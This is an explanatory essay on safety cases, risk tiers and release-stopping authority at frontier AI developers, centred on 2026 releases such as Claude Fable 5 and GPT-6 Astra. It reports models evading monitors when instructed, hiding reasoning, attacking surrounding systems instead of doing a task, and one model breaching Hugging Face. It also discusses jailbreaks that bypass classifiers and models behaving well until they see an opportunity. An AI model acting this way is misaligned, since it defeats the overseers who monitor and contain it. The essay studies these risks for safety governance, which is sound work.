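# Safety cases and the power to stop a release at frontier AI developers

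## The release decision and the tools for making it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a model to people outside the company, somebody has to judge how much harm those people, or the model itself, could do. Developers began to publish rules for that judgement in 2023, and have since started to borrow methods from older hazardous industries, mainly the *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It matters only if someone can act on it, so the subject also includes who, at a developer or in a government, has the power to stop a release.

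### What a developer decides

Besides whether to release a model, the developer usually decides who gets it, what sort of access they get, and which safeguards come with it. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter on requests, a limit on who may sign up, monitoring, or security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, with different access and safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers check its traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a rival model, and they send such requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers off, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders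 and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers still on. The same weights therefore carried quite different risks depending on the terms of release, so no single judgement of the model's safety could cover them all. Anthropic kept this split in September, when Fable 5.1 was open to all while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

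Customers reach all these versions over the internet, and the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. Anthropic can therefore withdraw the model after release, and it had to do so within days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls on 12 June that required the company to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

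A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. Anyone can download the files, run them on their own hardware, retrain the model, and leave out any filters the developer runs on its own servers. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies. For a hosted model, it may be enough to argue that the company will notice problems and fix them in time, but the argument for publishing weights has to cover anything anyone might later do with the model, including with tools that don't exist yet. Hosting a model still gives the developer only partial control, since a thief who copies the weights has in effect published them, and withdrawing the model does not undo harm it has already caused.

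Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts well before any release. Employees are less likely than strangers to misuse a model, but the model may be working near the company's code and research computers when testers know least about it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore has separate precautions for each stage: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests (which check whether the model behaves as intended) and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access.

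In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks. A check just before release would have come too late to help with the risks of training Astra.

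### Ratings, arguments and vetoes

This work has to start from a threat model, which is a specific account of how a model could lead to severe harm, by whom and by what steps. "The model is good at biology" is too general to be one, but "A student with no laboratory experience uses the model to fix failed steps in growing a pathogen" is closer, because a tester can check whether the model helps at those steps.

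A risk tier is one of a few ratings, each tied to what the developer must do before work or release may go ahead. A model typically enters a higher tier when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which stronger precautions become compulsory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, confirmed Astra as the first model at Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without anyone directing each step. Tiers let a company choose the rule before it knows which product the rule will delay, but they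 don't define when risks have been "sufficiently" reduced.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) insists that the argument must be about outcomes. A list of tests or proof that the developer followed its own policy is not enough. The writer has to explain why these add up to an acceptable risk, and the reader starts by assuming that they do not. The argument concerns residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. No test could directly measure a chance that small, so the developer has to rely heavily on reasoning. If the model is weak, the developer can make the fairly easy argument that it is unable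 to cause the harm (an *inability argument*). If the model is strong enough to cause the harm, the developer has to argue instead from the safeguards or from evidence that the model will not use its ability that way.

Stop authority is the recognised power to delay, block or reverse a release, rather than just object to it. Titles don't reliably show who has it. At OpenAI, under the same framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. On that description, the group can influence the decision but can't veto it. In September 2026, the company proposed a stronger check on training runs, in which several senior managers would review the safety case and each would be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report.

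### From rating to reopening

The tools fit together in a sequence:

1. Rate: testers measure the model against the thresholds and place it in a tier.
2. Argue: a team writes the safety case for this model on these terms of release.
3. Review: people who did not write the case look for holes in it.
4. Decide: someone with stop authority says yes, no, or yes with conditions.
5. Monitor: the developer watches what happens in use.
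6. Reopen: when something turns up that the argument did not allow for, the developer goes back to whichever step it undermines.

The middle steps of this process are standard practice elsewhere. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues add that the reviewers and the decision-maker can each reject a case and send it back to its writer with comments. So a rejection at step 3 or 4 often means that the argument or the safeguards need improving.

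A decision to approve a release with conditions deserves some suspicion. British defence projects sometimes pass a milestone with gaps in their safety evidence, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) lists questions for the official who allows it, including how the people who need to know about the limits will hear of them, who will enforce them, and whether several limits could interact and make things worse. The ministry also warns against rushing the answers under pressure to reach the milestone. The same questions and warning apply to a model that only vetted partners may use.

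Fable 5 went through the last two steps within its first month. The export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, and it regarded the bypass as minor. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The institute's researchers had suggested using a safety case in a similar way. When a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) appears in public, the response team checks the case from launch to see whether the existing safeguards already deal with it. It is awkward, though, that the government imposed the halt over a bypass the company did not think serious.

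Without tiers, a developer decides how much caution a model deserves after seeing the results, and probably after setting a launch date. Without a safety case, the person with the veto gets test reports and has to guess why anyone thought they were enough. Engineers ran into a version of this problem long ago. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) cites three researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s and had to annotate and cross-reference them to find the reasoning. They often found a convincing argument, "but the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader."

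A launch can go ahead despite a fatal flaw in the safety case if the reviewers who found it have no authority to stop the release. The case also slowly goes out of date, and nobody will notice without monitoring. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for this with a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better surrounding software, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. That margin is useful only if someone checks how much of it is left.

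### Piper Alpha and the British safety case

British nuclear engineers were writing safety cases for their designs by the end of the 1950s, after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. According to Rushby, the wider idea came from a government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, British regulators drafted rules along these lines. The European Community built on their draft after another chemical accident, at Seveso in Italy. The offshore oil industry kept an older system of work permits.

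On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, set off a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to the House of Commons on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen blamed failures of communication and weak management control. Senior managers at Occidental, the operator, had been too easily satisfied that all was well. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, some of which led to successful prosecutions, but the inspection system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety.

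Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should assess its installation and present the result to the regulator as a safety case, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. This would let the regulator keep a new installation from producing oil if its safety case was poor. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over the regulation of offshore safety, dates the resulting regulations to November 1992, with effect from 31 May 1993.

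Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade of the introduction of safety cases. This is encouraging but not strong evidence for safety cases in particular, because offshore safety also got a new regulator and the government had separately made rules on emergency shutdown valves. Older methods have also been followed by large improvements. Rushby cites figures showing that deaths from British boiler explosions fell by about 71%, from 636 in 1866–75 to 185 in 1886–95, under laws built around inspection and investigation, even as boiler pressures rose. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

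The better reason to use safety cases for AI is that fixed rules are based on lessons from past accidents, and a new kind of system has had few accidents to learn from. British engineers faced this problem with software in the late 1970s, when they were considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown relied on computers. They had no good way to fit computers into their safety case, so they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals.

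The British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, still has that requirement at its centre. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* page defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given operating environment". More recent academic versions are similar. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask for a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in its context. The defence definition's restriction to a given application and environment matters a great deal for AI, because a safety case for Fable 5 with its classifiers on does not cover the same weights with the classifiers off.

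### The developers' policies and the Seoul commitments

AI developers came to safety cases through their own safety policies, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found the same basic elements in three early policies. Each policy called for tests for dangerous abilities during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's precautions fell short.

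In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai jointly promised this. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each of them to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if they assess that the residual risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below it, they must not develop or deploy the model at all.

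This stop rule is worded about as strongly as possible, but the companies apply it themselves. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and assesses its own residual risk, and it may change its approach as long as it explains the change publicly. The companies promised to assign roles and responsibilities, but the text leaves open who inside a company can enforce the rule against a launch. It also does not mention safety cases, which Buhl and colleagues proposed five months later, partly to address self-assessment. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that it had followed its policy and why following it makes the model safe enough.

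Nobody has yet written a complete safety case for a frontier system. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute wrote that researchers do not know how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, and so cannot write "full and correct safety cases". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026, OpenAI still called them an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI by then also considered its original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Its new guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which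 can be months before there is a release to approve.

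## Setting risk tiers and what each one requires

To set risk tiers, a developer chooses which threat models to plan for, defines a capability threshold for each, picks tests that show when a model is approaching that threshold, and decides what the company must do once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful example because a model reached its top tier in 2026, and the company had to work out what that tier required.

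### Writing a tier

In version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The model must have a plausible route to causing the harm, and the ability involved must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not already cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research all qualified. Political persuasion was tracked in the 2023 version but did not qualify, and OpenAI now handles it through its usage policies. The criteria keep the list short enough to test properly, but they leave out harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, even likely ones.

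Each tracked danger has a High threshold for abilities that make an existing danger considerably worse and a Critical threshold for abilities that create a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human intervention |
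| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

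Most of these entries describe something the model lets a person do, which a tester can check. The last threshold is precise but could still come too late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the usual time for a new model generation. If the company waited three months to be sure the pace would last, its models would have advanced three generations by the time it declared the threshold crossed. This is presumably why the framework also lists the research agent as an earlier sign.

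Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes such as questions about failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. If the scores are high or confusing, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

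The alarm therefore has to go off before a model reaches the real threshold. Suppose that threshold is a score of 60, models gain two points a month, and the company tests every six months. A model that scores 50 today could reach 62 before the next test. To be safe, the company has to start preparing at 48. These figures are invented, and real progress is much less even, which is a reason for a wider margin.

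At the High tier, OpenAI must protect the model's weights and, for biology and cybersecurity, have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. At the Critical tier, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework defined when a model would reach Critical but did not list the measures required there. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier.

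OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible than before and welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because staff choose the measure of success for every safeguard at each deployment, when they already know which model is waiting to be released.

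### The systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The first framework from OpenAI (2023) had four risk levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and gave every model two scores in each risk category, one before safeguards and one after. The company could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was High or lower. Version 2 dropped Low and Medium because, OpenAI said, they had played no part in the actual work. It also dropped the score after safeguards. OpenAI now rates a model's capabilities and then decides separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

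Since May 2026, a parallel system, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has covered the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. It has three numbered tiers, and its Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. But its threshold for a catastrophe is much lower, at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the other framework dropped, though it calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prioritizes monitoring after release over testing before it.

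Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required a set of measures. The third, ASL-3, combined better protection of the weights with tighter controls on misuse. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give people with basic technical training serious help with chemical or biological weapons. In 2026 the company replaced the levels with thresholds that require a "strong argument" about the risk. Outsiders can check whether a fixed set of measures is in place, but those measures may not suit the next model. Under the new approach, the company has to address the risk from the specific model, but somebody has to judge whether its argument is strong.

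Since its first version in 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has set separate "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger, rather than one set for the whole model. Each level marks the point where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and below each level is an alert threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level, so staff had some time to prepare. The September 2025 version added levels for harmful manipulation. It requires a safety case review before a model that has reached a relevant level is released externally, and extends these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

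The three companies have moved towards the same design. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must present an argument showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tier is therefore less decisive than it was in 2023, when a score alone could block a release.

### What to rate, and who has to prove it

Capability is easier to rate than residual risk, because a tester can measure it once and apply the result to every product built on the same model. But developers can't decide on a release from capability alone, because that decision depends on residual risk.

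Rating a model after safeguards gives a direct answer, but one that is only as reliable as the safeguards. A new jailbreak could suddenly move a model from Medium back to Critical, and the score no longer holds if someone steals the weights. It makes sense to use the rating before safeguards to decide how well to guard the weights, and the rating after safeguards to decide on release, roughly as OpenAI's first framework did. When OpenAI gave up the second score, its releases became much harder for outsiders to check. An outsider could have compared a published "High after safeguards" with the rule and seen that the release broke it, but it is much harder to show that a company has not "sufficiently minimized" a risk.

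The number of tiers matters less than whether each one requires something different. OpenAI was right to remove levels that had no effect on anyone's work. The drawback is a large jump from High, where a release needs good safeguards, to Critical, where development is supposed to stop. Staff who are unsure about a borderline model know that a Critical rating could halt their project, which gives them a reason to interpret the evidence favorably. A tier between the two would make the jump smaller, but it would require more precise tests, and it is already hard to tell High from Critical with the present ones.

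Fixed tests protect against that sort of generosity, since the company picks the passing score before it sees the result, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's newest model at the time, describes a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. The indicative threshold was 80%, or 48 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, which is below the threshold. But it refused another 16 questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. That raised the score to 54, or 90%, which is above the threshold.

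Astra scored above the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High in biology, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and said laboratory studies might change that classification. I can see no test score that would have replaced this judgement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the general reason, which is that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has.

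When tests do not show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, a company following a "cannot rule out" rule treats the model as dangerous until it has evidence that the model is not. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost $100 million in delay and lost sales, and would prevent $2 billion in expected damage if the model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards are then worth adding if the probability that it has crossed is above 5%. A company that waits until it is more than 50% sure would forgo worthwhile safeguards for every model between 5% and 50%. Companies will tend to favour waiting because they pay for the delay, while most of the damage would fall on other people.

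The drawback is that tests can almost never rule out a risk, so a cautious company will put every new model in the higher tier. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. Once every model is rated High, the rating no longer distinguishes between them, and all the difficult decisions are about safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

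On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It would also slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

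The precautions took substantial computing power and delayed work. On 18 August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A large share of the Astra work was still on hold while engineers moved it to more secure systems. Under the rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. On 28 August, the company restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed the current version's rating.

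The best evidence for the Critical rating came from attacks on real software, which experts supervised without giving hints. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain hostile code. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took no more than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain higher privileges.

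In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and set two goals for the safeguards. The safeguards had to stop malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI announced in the same post that the safeguards already met the framework's test for release, so outsiders learned what the top tier required at the same time as they learned that Astra had met it.

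OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past the model about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but this estimate shows why OpenAI added classifiers, account bans and access restrictions.

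OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but restricted access to its strongest cyber functions. A small group of testers could use it for advanced work first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. According to the system card, with the ordinary safeguards Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, it fully answered only 3.5% of requests even with that access.

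The safeguards against the model's own actions look weaker. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the second safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when told to do so.

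The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for Sol. When told what its reasoning should contain, Astra could comply 93% of the time, up from 48%. The institute did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring, but the release depended partly on that safeguard, which had become weaker in the first model to need it at this level. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limits and noted that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

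### Whether the earlier rules would have allowed it

Under the 2023 framework, a model that scored Critical before safeguards could still be released if safeguards brought its score down to Medium, so the framework would not have banned Astra outright. One accepted way to lower the score was to limit access to trusted parties. The framework also called for dependable evidence that such a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

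OpenAI could have made a decent case for rating the public version Medium. The model rarely completed exploit tasks, and four outside firms that tried to jailbreak it found nothing that met the company's criteria for a serious bypass. The case for the Daybreak Blue version would have been much weaker, because it would have rested almost entirely on vetting users. So the old rules would probably have allowed the public release, but would have allowed the restricted one only if read generously. They would also have required OpenAI to publish a score for Astra with its safeguards on, which others could later have cited against the company.

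The 2025 rules required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Some Astra training and testing continued through August under the new controls. OpenAI followed its rule only if those controls amounted to a Critical standard, rather than a set of sensible measures it was still assembling. The framework never described the standard, so it gives no way to determine whether OpenAI complied.

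### How tiers fail

Much of the cyber threshold depends on words like "many" and "hardened". In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases. It did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A company that wanted to keep Astra at High could have cited these failures and pointed out that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the more cautious reading, which the wording did not require.

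Tests can also become too easy to be useful, and OpenAI retired two that it had used to assess High cyber ability for this reason. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn 41 known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. Some of that score may have come from memory. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about.

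A perfect score shows that a test is too easy for a model, but not how far the model's ability exceeds it. A replacement test has no track record, and someone has to choose a new threshold. OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set thresholds for three new tests of Critical ability in biology, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra scored below the thresholds on all three tests. Low scores can also mislead. Astra scored 0% on an older protein test that OpenAI was retiring, while Sol, a weaker model, scored 7.6%.

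A model whose risk is rated too low also gets weaker safeguards than it needs. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Tiers are meant to save effort this way, but they can leave a developer without monitoring where it has underestimated the risk.

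Companies also rewrite their rules as a model approaches a threshold. In May 2025, days before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. OpenAI announced in August 2026, when Astra was close to Critical, that it would revise its framework. There can be good reasons for such changes, since people who wrote rules in 2023 could not know what a 2026 model would be like. Some of OpenAI's changes, such as monitoring during training, also made the rules stricter. But a company that edits a threshold while a model is waiting knows how each change will affect that model's release. Other clauses let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

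As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised rewrite. It has issued parts of a replacement, including the September guidelines for training runs and the 18 November account of its precautions from research to release. Version 2, which leaves the Critical standard unwritten, is still the latest full text of the framework, and OpenAI released Astra under it.

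## Building the safety case

OpenAI's framework never described what would make a Critical model safe enough to release, so the company had to work out its own argument that Astra was. Clearer rules would have helped, but someone would still have had to argue that Astra, on its terms of release, met them. According to Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, the writer of a safety case first needs a precise claim about what "safe" means.

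### From the top claim down to a test

The top claim should name the system, the people who may use it, the period, the harm and the acceptable amount of harm. For example, a developer might claim that public use of a model from March through August, on the company's own servers and with all classifiers on, will add fewer than a stated number of expected deaths a year from weapons made by novices. Each of those phrases is an operating condition, so if the developer is still selling access in September, the safety case no longer covers that use.

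Researchers disagree about how to state how much risk is acceptable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the approved period as an example in *Safety Cases* (2024). Goemans, Buhl and colleagues declined to give a number in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), because test results could not yet support one and the calculation would look more rigorous than it was. That is honest, but a writer and a decision-maker can agree on the phrase "no unacceptable risk" while imagining very different odds. A rough number with stated assumptions seems better, if only because people can argue about the assumptions.

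Below the top claim, the writer keeps asking what would have to be true for it to hold, until each answer is something a test or a document can support. The template by Goemans and colleagues does this for cyberattacks. One path through it runs as follows:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It poses no such risk through known kinds of attack. (Another branch covers new kinds.)
3. It does not enable a technical person with no security training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could.
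4. With its help, such a person still scores below apprentice level on two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
5. The evidence is the scores, along with checks that the testers ran the puzzles properly and got the best out of the model.

Down to the third line, the writer divides each broad risk into narrower ones, and the argument holds only if these cover the whole risk. The fourth line replaces real attacks with puzzles, which assumes that the puzzles predict what people could do to a real power station. Most of the doubt in a safety case is about these assumptions. The split into known and new attacks, for example, is complete by definition, but only because "new" includes every attack nobody has thought of.

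A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would break a step in the argument. Goemans and colleagues list several. Staff under commercial pressure might choose puzzles that the model happens to be bad at. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of threats may have gaps. A hostile state might have better training data than the testers and get better performance from the model. Their answers include outside checks on the choice of puzzles, help from national security agencies, and thresholds low enough to leave a margin. They don't answer the defeater that developers have strong incentives not to take a model off the market, and leave that to whoever writes a full case. Unanswered defeaters should also be listed so that the person making the decision can take them into account.

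The template treats every claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Suppose a case needs ten independent claims to hold and the writer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A failed claim does not necessarily lead to disaster, but the argument no longer rules it out. Someone who reads ten "very likely" claims one at a time will probably end up well over 60% confident in the case.

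Writers usually draw a safety case as a tree. Goemans and colleagues use claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, which has one type of box for each of the three. Goal structuring notation (GSN) uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for arguments and "solutions" for evidence, and adds boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. A reader of either kind of diagram starts at the top and checks whether the boxes under each claim give a reason to believe it. A branch that goes straight from a broad claim to a document, with no argument in between, deserves closer scrutiny.

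### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). The fourth reason is that a credible head of the security firm says the diamond is safe (deference).

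For an inability argument, the developer lists the ways people or the model itself could cause the harm, and designs safe tasks that anyone able to cause the harm could also do. It then shows that the model fails these tasks. This is harder than showing that a model succeeds, since a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly. Testers therefore also fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of people doing the tasks. If it still fails by a wide margin, that is good evidence of inability.

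Inability arguments stop holding because useful abilities and dangerous ones overlap. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also be able to do some dangerous things, such as earning money online and copying itself. The argument can also fail without a new model, when users build better software around an existing one. Goemans and colleagues published their template for a cyber inability argument in November 2024, when developers relied largely on such arguments, but it was no use for Astra, which OpenAI released 22 months later.

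In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions around the system prevent it from causing the harm, and needs evidence that neither the users nor the model can get past them.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm and argues that it won't. The developer has to show that the model behaves well under determined attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and give a reason to expect the same after release. Using other models to monitor the first can strengthen the argument. If a model and its two monitors each fail independently in one of every 1,000 cases, all three fail together in one of every billion. But if one jailbreak works on all three, the odds could be close to one in 1,000 again. So the developer has to look for shared causes of failure, such as common training data, a planted trigger, or models that behave well only until they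 see a good opportunity not to. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling out that last cause in advanced systems would probably take fundamental research advances.

Deference means accepting an AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe. To justify it, the developer needs evidence that the adviser is at least as competent as the human experts, and a trustworthiness argument for the adviser itself. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues considered AI systems far from credible enough for this. But a developer can gradually come to defer to AI without arguing that doing so is justified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that once models can automate AI research, they might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

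### A worked case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so its developer cannot make an inability argument. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

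The top claim is that the assistant does not increase the risk above a threshold, T. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route.
- The added risk on that route stays below T as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

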